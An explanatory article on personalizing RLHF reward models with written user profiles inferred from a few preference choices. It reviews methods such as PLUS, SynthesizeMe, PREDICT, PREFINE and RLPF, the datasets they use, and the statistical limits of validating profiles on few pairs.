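# Inferring written user profiles from a few choices to personalize reward models

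## What is a written user profile, and how does a reward model use it?

A reward model scores an AI system's responses, giving higher scores to the ones people prefer. Developers train it on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person chose. They then use the scores to steer a language model. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting chatbots to what people want. An ordinary reward model uses the same scoring function for everybody. A personalized one also uses information about the person whose choice it has to predict, such as a written user profile. To produce the profile, a language model reads a handful of the person's past preference pairs (the history) and writes a few sentences about what the person seems to like. The reward model then receives those sentences together with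 each response. Papers also call such a profile a "persona" or "user summary".

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave a language model three past choices made by one participant in PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations that paid participants held and rated. The model wrote a profile of a user who wants detailed explanations and several credible sources, on subjects such as comparing charities or architectural advice, and who prefers facts to unsupported opinions. In another conversation, the same person had asked whether anti-abortion policy has to do with religious belief. One response linked the two, named Catholicism, Protestantism and Orthodox Judaism, and added that religious pro-choice views also exist. The other presented the policy as a medical matter, though it included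 the caveat that belief can influence people's views. The reward model has to use the profile, the prompt and the two responses to predict which response the person chose.

The person chose the longer answer with the named traditions, as the profile would lead one to expect. It's a weak test, though. The rejected answer is also the less accurate one, and plenty of people with no special love of sources would have turned it down. (In the survey before the conversations, this participant rated the importance of personalization at 21 out of 100.)

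### One scoring function for everybody

Reward models usually rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

p(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, given the prompt. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 100 and 50 give the same probability as scores of 50 and 0. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

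If two users see the same pair and one picks A while the other picks B, the training loss on these two records is −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), where d = r(A) − r(B). This loss is smallest at d = 0, so the best the model can do is give both responses the same score and predict a 50% chance that each user picks A. More data from the same two people won't help, because r has no input that distinguishes them.

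When users split unequally, the outcome is worse for the minority. If 70% of users pick A, the loss is smallest where σ(d) = 0.7, which gives A a lead of about 0.85 points. The model then scores A higher for everyone, which is wrong for the other 30% of users every time. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports both outcomes in simulated robot tasks. In a maze where users wanted the robot to go to two different places, the shared reward averaged over the two. In a house where most simulated users wanted a bowl on the desk, the shared reward favored the desk.

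A good overall score can hide this failure. Poddar and colleagues tested a shared reward model on a data set about pets, in which simulated users agree on most comparisons and disagree only about dogs and cats. The model got 95% of all pairs right, but 63% of the dog-and-cat pairs.

### What can stand for the user

The repair is to give the scoring function a second input, z, that carries information about the user:

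p(A over B | z) = σ(r(A|z) − r(B|z))

The same response can now get a high score with one user's z and a low score with another's, so users with opposite preferences no longer cancel out. z affects the prediction only if it changes the *gap* between the two responses' scores. If a profile raises both scores by the same amount, the prediction does not change. The formula also allows the model to ignore z entirely, and a model that does so can still predict fairly well wherever most people agree.

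These methods compute z from the user's history. An account number would be the simplest z, but data sets often lack one, partly for privacy reasons, and a number that wasn't in the training data gives the model no information about a new user. The methods differ in what they turn the history into.

With a written profile, z is text. Nam and colleagues put it before the new conversation, phrased in the first person as a summary of "my preferences based on previous conversations" to keep in mind. They call their method Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS) and request summaries of fewer than 100 words on PRISM and fewer than 50 on simpler data.

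With in-context examples, z is the raw history of past prompts, each with its chosen and rejected responses, pasted into the input. This keeps the whole history but makes the input long. Nam and colleagues argue that a reward model finds it harder to learn from such inputs and tends to learn the topics of the old conversations instead of the user's preferences.

With a user embedding, z is a vector of numbers. In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), developed by Poddar and colleagues, a language model converts each past response into numbers. A small network then merges the chosen and rejected responses of each pair, and an attention layer combines the pairs into a probability distribution over vectors, from which the method draws z. In the version built on GPT-2, a small language model, z has 512 numbers per user. The reward model joins z to the numbers that represent the new response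 and computes a score from both.

Nam and colleagues suspect that compressing rich text into a fixed-length vector loses accuracy, and they cite earlier work to that effect. Poddar and colleagues knew of the same work but reported that their design could compress a user's preferences without a loss. A written profile also compresses preferences, and the reward model can't use anything the writer leaves out. But a person can read a profile, unlike a vector. Nam and colleagues suggest showing users their own profiles and letting them correct what is wrong.

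### Trained reward models and prompted judges

Either a trained reward model or an LLM judge can use a profile. A trained reward model is a language model whose weights developers have adjusted on thousands of preference pairs. It outputs a number for each response, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two of these numbers into a prediction of which response the user would prefer. An LLM judge is an ordinary language model without this training. Its prompt contains the conversation, both responses, an instruction to name the response the user would prefer, and perhaps a profile. It may reason in writing before it answers "first" or "second".

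*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) popularized the use of language models as judges. It reported that strong models agreed with human judgments more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. The result was about which answer is better in general, so it didn't show whether a judge can predict one person's choices.

A judge is convenient because it works with commercial models whose weights outsiders can't access, and with brand-new users. It also has quirks, such as sensitivity to the order of the two responses. When Nam and colleagues measured how much a profile helps a judge, they shuffled the order from pair to pair but kept each pair's order the same with and without the profile, so that only the profile could change the result.

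A trained reward model has learned what the raters in one data set tend to like before it sees any profile, and this helps its predictions a lot. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) compared an LLM judge with a trained reward model on votes from the website Chatbot Arena, giving neither any user information. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 57% of the choices as a judge and 71% after training as a reward model. Part of that gap may exist because Ryan and colleagues dropped test pairs that a panel of LLM judges had all got right. The judge's score also depends heavily on the model used. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, reached 68% without a profile, though Ryan and colleagues warn that its makers may have trained it on these public votes. To measure what a profile adds, researchers should therefore compare the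 same judge, or the same reward model, with and without the profile.

### Few choices, and several reasons for each

The measure throughout is held-out accuracy, the share of a user's unseen preference pairs that the model predicts correctly. Random guessing gives 50%. Ryan and colleagues identify two obstacles to doing much better.

A usable history of a person's choices often has only 5 to 15 pairs. The median Chatbot Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark has 7. Ryan and colleagues sort each user's conversations by date, write the profile from the first half, check it on the next 20% and test on the last 30%. For the median user, that leaves three or four choices for writing the profile, about one for checking it and about two for the test.

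Four choices between two options can distinguish at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of user, and fewer in practice, because nearly everybody will make some of the same choices. The prompts add some information, since people reveal their interests in what they ask about. But a profile of several sentences must still get much of its content from what the language model has learned about people in general, and rather little from this user's behavior.

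The other obstacle is that a preference pair records which response the user chose, but not why. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. Their example is PRISM's User 163, who asked a chatbot for its view on abortion. The language model asked to explain the choice described the first response as more utilitarian and guessed that the user liked the more empathetic tone of the second. The finished profile therefore describes someone who values "information, empathy, and nuance". That may be right, but the user could also have agreed with the second response's position, liked its length, or disliked one phrase in the first. A single pair fits all of these explanations, and they lead to different predictions about the next pair.

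Language models can explain the same person's choices very differently. Ten models wrote profiles of another PRISM participant, User 1118, whose conversations touched on a kale salad, the television series *Welcome to Wrexham* and organized religion. Gemini 2.5 Flash described a pragmatic person who wants direct answers and dislikes verbose explanations. Llama 3.2 3B wrote that the user occasionally wants directness but generally prefers comprehensive discussions. GPT-4o-mini's profile put nuance and balance first. Given a short answer and a thorough one, a reward model would make opposite predictions about this person's preference depending on which profile it used.

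Asking people for their reasons is of limited help. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had participants rate how much qualities such as good writing had mattered to their choice of a model. Those ratings correlated only weakly with what the same people had said was important in a survey beforehand. Kirk and colleagues told the chatbots to keep their responses to 50 words or fewer so that length would not drive the ratings.

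### Real and simulated users

Research on written profiles relies on a few data sets, and the most important fact about each is where its labels come from.

Chatbot Arena and PRISM record the choices of real people. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), visitors to Chatbot Arena type their own question, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It uses the votes to rank models, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported a total of more than 3 million. The data is less useful for studying individuals than that total suggests. The public release that Ryan and colleagues used has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about two and a half each, and only 1,004 users had compared five or more pairs of responses. Many visitors also come to test the models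 with trick questions or software errors, which reveal little about their tastes.

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Each participant first filled in a survey and described in their own words how an AI should behave. Participants then had up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to their values, and two on a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The top-rated model then continued the conversation alone, giving two responses at each further turn, and the participant rated those too.

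PRISM contains ratings, which researchers have to convert into preference pairs. Ryan and colleagues take every possible pair of answers within a turn and drop those whose ratings differ by less than 10%. Four rated answers to one prompt can give six pairs, so the median PRISM user in their benchmark, with 22 pairs from about five conversations, made considerably fewer than 22 separate decisions.

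That benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, contains the parts of Chatbot Arena and PRISM that pass three filters: the user has at least five pairs, reasonable people could disagree about the prompt, and LLM judges found the pair contested. Nam and colleagues did not apply these filters to PRISM. They trained on 1,000 users who had completed everything, with three past examples for each. The two papers' accuracies on PRISM are therefore not comparable.

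With simulated users, a rule or another model makes the choices. Poddar and colleagues built three datasets of such choices because, they wrote, realistic preference data from diverse users did not yet exist at scale. For Pets, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. All simulated users like birds best and rabbits least, but one group prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. A user's ranking of the animals determines which sentence they choose. The other two datasets reuse UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Each simulated user always picks the response that scores higher on one of these qualities. UltraFeedback-P2 has a helpfulness user and an honesty user, and UltraFeedback-P4 has one user for each of the four qualities. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs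 on which all the users agree.

In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) wanted to simulate users with less obvious tastes. They defined each user as a random set of weights over ten existing reward models, so a user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores. This method can generate any number of users, and no single word describes any of them. They state that they do not claim to depict human behavior with high fidelity.

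| Data | Who chooses | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, in PersonalRewardBench | Website visitors | 131 users, 1,338 pairs, median 7 per user |
| PRISM, in PersonalRewardBench | Paid participants | 723 users, 16,705 pairs, median 22 per user |
| Pets | A fixed ranking of animals | 2 kinds of user; 1,970 training and 194 test examples in Nam and colleagues' version |
| UltraFeedback-P2 | The higher score on one quality | 2 kinds of user, about 4,000 pairs each |
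| UltraFeedback-P4 | The higher score on one quality | 4 kinds of user, about 7,500 pairs each |
| PersonalLLM | A weighted mix of ten reward models | Any number of users; 10,402 prompts with 8 responses each |

A simulated user in Pets or UltraFeedback has a consistent taste that fits into one short sentence and belongs to one of two or four types that appeared many times in the model's training data. Researchers can give this true profile to the reward model to see how well it does with a perfect description. When Nam and colleagues did so, accuracy was 100% on Pets and about 69% on UltraFeedback-P2. No such profile is available for a real person. The nearest substitute on PRISM was the participants' own survey answers, which gave 63% accuracy, and nobody knows how far that is from the accuracy a perfect profile would give.

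A shared reward model does well on pairs where users agree, so removing those pairs makes any method that can identify the user look much better by comparison. Real choices mix personal taste with a general sense of what makes a good answer, which a shared model already captures. Nam and colleagues tested VPL's learned vectors on both kinds of data. The vectors raised accuracy from the shared model's 44% to 100% on Pets, but only from 59.8% to 60.4% on new conversations from PRISM users.

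## How can a profile be inferred from a few choices and checked?

The simplest way to get a written profile is to paste a person's history into a prompt and ask a language model to describe the person. The model will produce a fluent description whether or not the choices support it. Researchers have tried to improve on this by telling the model which traits to look for, or by proposing explanations of a person's choices and keeping those that predict that person's other choices (generate-and-verify).

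Zhang (2024), in *Guided Profile Generation Improves Personalization with LLMs*, asks the model one fixed question before requesting a profile. For someone's tweets, the question is which feature is most distinctive: capitalization, emoji, abbreviation or punctuation. The profile builds on the answer. For Amazon purchases, Zhang asks for the category of each product. GPT-3.5 then had to pick which of four products the person had bought. It got 48% right from the raw purchase history, 55% when Zhang added an unguided profile and 65% with a guided one. But the three wrong products always came from categories in which the person had never bought anything, so a list of categories is nearly enough to identify the right product. On replies to Reddit posts, the guided profile did no better than the unguided one.

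A fixed question also limits what the profile can contain. Someone whose tweets are unusually sarcastic will still get a profile about punctuation or emoji. And Zhang's method doesn't test the profile before using it.

### SynthesizeMe, step by step

Ryan and colleagues designed SynthesizeMe to work without preset categories and to test its explanations. For the median PRISM user, it has 11 training pairs and 4 validation pairs, with 7 more reserved for the final test.

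SynthesizeMe starts by having a language model guess the user's choices. The model receives the prompt and both responses from a training pair, but not the user's choice or any other information about the user. Ryan and colleagues ask it for one to three speculations about what this person might like, and tell it that it's okay to be wrong. The model writes out its reasoning and picks a response. If the user chose that response, SynthesizeMe keeps the reasoning with the pair. Otherwise it discards the reasoning.

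SynthesizeMe does this ten times, each time on a random subset of the training pairs, which gives ten sets of surviving explanations. It puts each set into an LLM judge's prompt as worked examples and counts how many of the four validation pairs the judge gets right. It keeps the set with the highest count.

(Ryan and colleagues write at one point that they "reject reasoning traces that improve prediction on the validation set". This is a slip. Their algorithm and their formula both keep the helpful traces, and elsewhere in the paper they describe retaining only the hypotheses that raise validation accuracy. The wording may come from "rejection sampling", their name for the procedure in an appendix.)

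A language model then reads the winning set and writes the profile in a single call. After that the guessing starts again, this time with the profile in the prompt. Ten more trials produce ten sets of correctly guessed pairs, and SynthesizeMe keeps the set that does best on the same four validation pairs. These pairs serve as in-context examples, and the finished prompt contains both them and the profile. In symbols:

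R* = argmax over i = 1, …, 10 of EVAL(BOOTSTRAP(training pairs, no profile)ᵢ, validation pairs)

π = WRITE(R*, Θ)

D* = argmax over j = 1, …, 10 of EVAL(BOOTSTRAP(training pairs, π)ⱼ, validation pairs)

BOOTSTRAP means guessing and keeping the correct guesses, and EVAL means accuracy on the validation pairs. R* is the winning set of explanations, π is the profile, D* is the set of chosen examples, and Θ is the prompt for writing the profile. For the median PRISM user, the whole procedure takes up to about 300 language model calls.

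SynthesizeMe uses one argmax to choose the explanations and another to choose the examples, but it writes only one profile, π, and never compares it with an alternative. If the model adds a sentence to π that none of the explanations support, no later step removes it.

Discarding the wrong guesses can also lose useful information. In the first round the model has no information about the user, so it will tend to guess right where the user chose as most people would. If a user prefers a blunt answer where nearly everyone else would take the tactful one, that choice is unusually informative about the user, but the model probably guesses it wrong and the reasoning about it is discarded. The profile writer can still receive the pair itself, because SynthesizeMe also includes up to four examples without reasoning.

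A model could instead learn the profile from its wrong guesses. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) describes such a baseline, adapted from an earlier method called PersonaX. The profile starts as "Currently Unknown". The model receives two records, only one of which reflects the user's preferences, and has to pick that one and explain why. After a wrong pick, it analyzes the mistake and revises the profile, with at most one retry per pair, so a surprising choice changes the profile more than an expected one.

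### Tuning the prompt that writes the profile

Ryan and colleagues began with a plain version of Θ, an instruction to read the user's judgments, with the reasoning for each, and concisely build a persona from them. They then optimized this instruction with MIPROv2, part of the programming library DSPy. MIPROv2 generated 20 candidate instructions and 20 candidate sets of sample profiles for PRISM users in the training group. It ran 30 trials to find a combination that worked well.

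To score a candidate prompt, the optimizer has a language model write profiles for a separate group of 65 PRISM users. It then measures how much these profiles raise an LLM judge's accuracy on the users' last pairs, compared with no profile. The optimization only has to run once. Ryan and colleagues reused the resulting prompt on Chatbot Arena users without further tuning, and they used the prompt tuned with their largest model for the smaller models.

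This check uses much more data than the one on each user's validation pairs, since 65 users have roughly 450 final pairs between them. But it favors any wording that raises accuracy, however odd. The optimized instruction for Llama 3.1 8B casts the model as a detective on a case of "eerie and surreal events". The one for Llama 3.3 70B calls for a persona that acknowledges the user's "struggles with pessimism and hopelessness" and highlights their motivation to create positive change. It also mentions contemporary approaches, art and social justice. These look like the traits of one or two PRISM participants, but the instructions are used to describe every user.

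Some of this seems to have ended up in the profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that User 1118, the participant with the kale salad, appreciates "contemporary approaches" and may want help forming views on "creating positive change". It also listed art among the topics they want information on. These details more likely came from the prompt, since little in a conversation about salad, a television series or organized religion points to them.

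### How much can a few validation pairs prove?

If an explanation is worthless, a judge using it does no better than a coin flip, and gets three validation pairs all right with probability (1/2)^3 = 1/8. With ten independent explanations of this kind, the chance that at least one gets all three right is 1 − (7/8)^10, or about 74%. The best of ten candidates will therefore probably get a perfect score even if all ten are worthless. With ten validation pairs instead of three, the chance of a perfect score falls to 1 − (1023/1024)^10, or about 1%.

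| Validation pairs | One guessing candidate gets all of them right | At least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (median Chatbot Arena user) | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 74% |
| 4 (median PRISM user) | 6.3% | 48% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

With a single validation pair, a candidate scores either 0 or 1, so if ten candidates predict no better than chance, about five will tie for first place. It takes eight validation pairs to bring the chance that any of the ten gets a perfect score by luck below 5%. SynthesizeMe sets aside 20% of a user's pairs for validation, so the user would need 40 pairs in total.

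It's also hard to identify a good explanation from a few choices. Suppose one candidate in ten predicts 70% of the user's choices correctly, while the other nine do no better than chance. If a randomly picked candidate predicts three out of three pairs correctly, the probability that it is the good one rises from 10% to only 23%. If it predicts ten out of ten correctly, the probability is 76%.

These figures assume that the candidates are independent, but real candidates will often be right or wrong together because the same language model writes them all, the random subsets come from the same few training pairs, and every candidate is tested on the same validation pairs. If all ten always agreed, the chance of a lucky perfect score on three pairs would fall to 1 in 8, but selecting among them would make no difference. With partial agreement, the chance lies between 1 in 8 and the figure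 for independent candidates.

The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, beat chance on Chatbot Arena even without a profile. A set of explanations can therefore do well in validation without fitting the user, because the judge can predict fairly well what people like in general.

More pairs would not remove every difficulty either, because a profile can predict a choice correctly for the wrong reason. If a user picks a short, polite answer over a long, curt one, "likes brevity" and "likes courtesy" both predict the choice. Validation can separate two such explanations only on pairs where their predictions differ, such as one where the short answer is the rude one, and a handful of pairs may include none. On PRISM the risk is greater than the number of pairs suggests, since a user's four validation pairs may all come from the same prompt.

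The held-out accuracy that Ryan and colleagues report is still valid, because they measure it on pairs that played no part in the selection. Even a weak check can help on average over hundreds of users, though it may often pick the wrong explanation for a particular user. Ryan and colleagues found that more trials improved accuracy, which suggests that the selection helps, and they stopped at ten to limit the running time. It is unclear how much the selection helps, because their ablations (versions of the method with a part missing) leave out the profile or the examples but not the validation. Passing validation on one to four pairs is very little reason to trust an explanation for any one person.

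### Comparing whole pieces of behavior

A piece of writing provides far more information than a preference pair, which provides one bit. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses this extra information. In its main test, GPT-4o simulates a user who writes emails and summaries according to a hidden list of preferences. One user wants emails to be blatantly sarcastic and informal, with hyperboles and a third-person perspective.

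An AI agent does the same email-writing task as the user, following the preferences PREDICT has inferred so far (none at the start). A language model compares the two emails and revises the inferred preferences to explain the difference. The agent then writes the email again using the revised preferences. This repeats until the agent's email matches the user's or the preferences have been revised three times.

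The loop tests a stated preference by the behavior it leads to. If the agent follows the current list and its email is earnest where the user's was sarcastic, comparing the two shows what the list is missing. A wrong prediction on a preference pair shows only that there is an error somewhere. But the loop doesn't carry over directly to preference pairs, because the user wrote neither response and may dislike much about the one they chose. Revising a profile until it reproduces the chosen response would therefore be a mistake.

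A list of preferences that reproduces one email may fit only that email. PREDICT therefore splits the list into single preferences and checks each against related examples from the same user. A language model rates each example from −2, if it strongly contradicts the preference, to +2, if it strongly confirms it. Once the model has rated at least two examples, PREDICT drops the preference if its average rating is below 0.25. It can therefore drop a preference that no example contradicts. For instance, if one example somewhat confirms a preference and four are neutral, the average is only 0.2.

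Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report results on a scale where 0 is an agent with no list of the user's preferences and 100 is an agent with the true list. Refining the preferences through repeated attempts added 9.0 points on average. Validation added 5.2 points for emails, 1.6 for summaries, and 7.0 in a small grid world where simulated users collect objects whose shapes or colors they like.

The grid world allows a direct comparison between inferred and true preferences. Each simulated user has exactly four: a liked shape, a liked color, a disliked shape and a disliked color. The comparison score is the number of preferences on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so a perfect match scores 1. PREDICT averaged 0.49 with validation and 0.48 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Even though the users had four simple preferences and were fully consistent,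 the inferred list only partly matched the true one. Users also pick up objects they don't care about if these lie on their route, and the text description of their walk doesn't show which ones those are. A collected object therefore doesn't prove that the user likes it, just as a chosen response doesn't prove that the user liked its tone.

### When does checking pay off?

Results from PROSE, a successor to PREDICT, suggest that the benefit of checking can be small. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROSE, which keeps the two-part design and allows up to five rounds of refinement, and tests it with four language models. Refinement added 14.8 points on the same kind of scale. Checking the preferences against the user's other writing added 1.7 points to output quality and 1.5 to the similarity between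 the inferred and true preferences.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues looked through the logs to find out why. The check was removing the right sort of preferences, but this made little difference. Some of the deleted preferences, such as "be concise and direct", described what a language model does anyway. Others, such as "include personal details about characters", fitted a single passage, and the agent ignored them when they didn't apply. The researchers still favor deleting them, since a shorter list uses fewer tokens. However, the full method used about six times as many tokens as a version with one inference and no check.

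Checking made a very large difference in a task where errors do damage. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) studied assistants that make bookings and have to fill in details the user left out. If a user has picked cheap restaurants, free attractions and compact cars, the assistant should book economy class, even though the user has never mentioned flights. The paper's method, PREFINE, keeps a short written hypothesis about the user and updates it after every session. A language model checks each new version against the full record of the user's past sessions. It checks whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, whether the hypothesis is general enough to reuse, whether the assistant can act on it, and whether it still holds over time. If a version fails, PREFINE uses the verifier's criticism to try again, up to five times.

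Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of the method. The scores below are averages over three language models for requests where the current conversation contains no hints. A score of 100 would mean that the assistant filled in every detail correctly.

| What the assistant has to go on | Score |
|---|---|
| The full history, no hypothesis | 29.7 |
| A hypothesis, with no refinement or check | 21.5 |
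| A hypothesis after up to five refinements, unchecked | 13.4 |
| A hypothesis after up to five refinements, with the verifier | 57.9 |

An unchecked hypothesis performed worse than the raw history, and refining it reduced performance further. One plausible reason is that PREFINE carries the hypothesis forward from session to session. Without a check against the whole record, each revision can pull it toward whatever the user did last, and these errors accumulate. PROSE also stores preferences, but the writing agent can disregard an irrelevant one. By contrast, a booking has to be economy or business, so a wrong hypothesis produces a wrong booking.

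Predicting a choice between two responses is more like the booking than the email, since a stray sentence in a profile could change a close decision. But the preferences of PREFINE's users were much easier to infer than those of real users. Yoon and colleagues built each user from about 15 sessions of existing dialogues, with more actions that fit the target preference than actions that went against it. Every history therefore contained a pattern, which was always one of five. In a manual check, the final hypothesis captured at least one of the user's labeled preferences in 83% of the histories. PREFINE's verifier assesses whether the record supports the hypothesis, rather than counting correct predictions as SynthesizeMe's validation does.

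### Testing an explanation on the choices that suggested it

With so few choices, a method may use all of them both to propose explanations and to test them. *HyPerAlign* (Gârbacea and Tan, 2025) does this with writing samples, of which it has seven per author in its main data sets. It uses a system called HypoGenic, which proposes hypotheses about the author and ranks them by their accuracy on the training samples. An upper-confidence-bound rule adds a bonus to the scores of hypotheses that have been tested only a few times, so that one unlucky result doesn't eliminate them early. This spreads the testing more sensibly, but the hypotheses are still tested on the samples used to propose them, so their accuracy isn't independent evidence.

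*Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), applies a similar idea to preference pairs. For each pair, a language model proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then judges which output in every pair each remaining principle favors, or marks the principle "not relevant". The method discards principles that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs and ranks the rest by the number of choices they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly. In a trial with 30 artificial pairs, which followed rules such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon to raspberry ice cream, the resulting principles often came close to those rules.

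A principle proposed to explain a pair will normally get that pair right, so it starts with one correct prediction. Findeis and colleagues mostly use enough pairs for this not to matter. On one data set, they used 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to measure how well they predict. A worthless principle that made a prediction for each of the first 65 would get about 33 right and 32 wrong. With only four pairs from one person, a worthless principle would on average get 2.5 right and 1.5 wrong, or 63%, and would look predictive. SynthesizeMe avoids this by setting validation pairs aside, which leaves even fewer pairs to infer from.

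### Asking the person

Showing people the inferred statements can help make up for having few choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports such an experiment with 450 participants who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between movies. In one condition, participants could affirm or remove statements about their preferences. A yes or no to "prefers older films" applies to every later choice between an old film and a new one, so it can be more informative than another preference pair.

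People may be wrong about themselves, as the weak link in PRISM between stated priorities and later reported reasons suggests. The researchers therefore also tested the corrected model on unseen choices and measured the change in accuracy for each participant. They set its adjustable parameters on other participants' data, so that each person's own few choices were left for the test. They also asked participants to rate the predictions of the corrected and uncorrected models on pairs where the two disagreed, since only those pairs can show which model fits the person better.

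## Can a model be trained to write profiles that predict choices?

SynthesizeMe, PREDICT and PREFINE improve profiles by changing the prompt or checking the result, without updating the weights of their language models. Another approach is to train the model that writes the profile, known as the summarizer. Ordinary supervised training would need examples of correct profiles, which nobody has for real people. Researchers therefore judge a profile by whether a second model can use it to predict what the person chose. Reinforcement learning then makes the summarizer more likely to write profiles like those that led to correct predictions.

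### A fixed predictor

*RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write profiles that predict people's choices of films, books and places, rather than chatbot responses. The summarizer, Google's small Gemini 1.0 Nano-2, reads a list of 50 items with the person's ratings and writes a summary. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a larger model whose weights stay fixed, reads only the summary and picks the person's next item from four options. The summarizer gets a reward of 1 if the pick is correct and 0 if it is wrong, plus a bonus for short summaries.

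The training also includes a penalty that grows as the summarizer's word probabilities move away from those of the original model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty is meant to keep the summaries readable and to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

Predictions from the trained summaries were 13.4% better on average than those from the untrained model's summaries. They were also 12.4% better than predictions from the full list of 50 items, though the summaries were only about a quarter as long. A predictor trained directly on the same task did better still, with 94% accuracy, but it scored zero on every other task. Wu and colleagues trained the summaries only for predicting the next item, yet these summaries beat untrained ones in 16 of 19 tests with other tasks or data, such as naming a person's favorite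 film genre. They were worse for guessing a person's age.

The trained summaries were also more factual than the untrained ones in 61% to 78% of cases, depending on the data set, according to a stronger Gemini model that compared them. Untrained summaries sometimes mentioned popular films such as *The Godfather* that weren't on the person's list. Training made such errors rarer but did not eliminate them. Some trained summaries also contained stock phrases like "I am always up for a good recommendation", which use up a few words but otherwise neither help nor hurt the prediction.

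### Training the summarizer and the reward model together

Gemini 1.0 Pro could act as a fixed predictor because it already had a lot of knowledge about films and books. A reward model usually has to learn from preference data before it can use a profile. It therefore needs profiles to train on, but the summarizer that writes them needs a working reward model. PLUS, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains the summarizer and the reward model at the same time.

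The summarizer π_θ reads a user's history c and writes a profile z. The reward model r_φ reads z and scores two responses from another of the user's preference pairs: A, which the user chose, and B, which the user rejected. Both models are trained to minimize the same loss:

L(φ, θ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(A|z) − r_φ(B|z))], with z sampled from π_θ(z|c)

Here φ and θ are the weights of the two models, and E is the average over users, pairs and sampled profiles. This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with a profile added to the input.

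For the reward model, training works as usual: calculus gives the direction in which to nudge each weight to lower the loss. This doesn't work for the summarizer, because it outputs whole words and there is no small step from "cats" to "dogs". Nam and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. The summarizer gets no reward until the profile is complete, and then it gets

R = log σ(r_φ(A|z) − r_φ(B|z))

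The reward is always negative, and closer to zero is better. If both responses get the same score, the reward is −0.69. It rises to −0.05 if the chosen response scores three points higher and falls to −3.05 if it scores three points lower. A confident mistake therefore lowers a profile's reward much more than a confident correct prediction raises it.

The reward applies to the whole profile, so the training algorithm has to estimate which words contributed to it. PLUS uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network, the critic, to estimate at each word what reward the finished profile will get. If this estimate rises after a word, PPO makes that word more likely in similar contexts. PPO also limits how much each update changes the summarizer, by giving no further credit once a word's probability has changed by about 20%.

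Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a batch of histories, each with one further preference pair from the same user.
2. Have the summarizer write a profile from each history, and compute the rewards.
3. Update the summarizer while the reward model stays fixed.
4. Update the reward model on the same profiles while the summarizer stays fixed.

The reward model keeps changing, so the same profile can receive a different reward in a later round. Nam and colleagues chose PPO because it works well when several models learn at once, but they warn that training may still be sensitive to settings such as the learning rates.

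Each profile is rewarded for predicting a single choice, so the feedback is very noisy. If nearly everyone would have chosen A, almost any profile gets a good reward. The noise averages out over the 10,000 training examples of UltraFeedback-P2 or the 40,000 of UltraFeedback-P4, so the summarizer can learn which kinds of statement tend to help across many users. But the training doesn't verify that any given statement is right for a particular user.

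### What joint training adds

Nam and colleagues tested whether both models need training by keeping one or the other fixed. The table gives held-out accuracy in percent. It also includes a reward model given no profile and one given the user's true preference in words. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Summarizer | Reward model | UltraFeedback-P2 | UltraFeedback-P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
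| None | Trained, 3B | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, 3B | Trained, 0.5B | 59.9 | 56.4 |
| Fixed, 3B | Trained, 3B | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o, fixed | Trained, 3B | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| Trained, 3B | Fixed, 0.5B | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Trained, 3B | Fixed, 1.5B | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| Trained, 3B | Fixed, 3B | 42.2 | 53.5 |
| Trained, 3B | Trained, 0.5B | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| Trained, 3B | Trained, 3B | 69.9 | 62.5 |
| True preference given | Trained, 3B | 69.0 | 73.1 |

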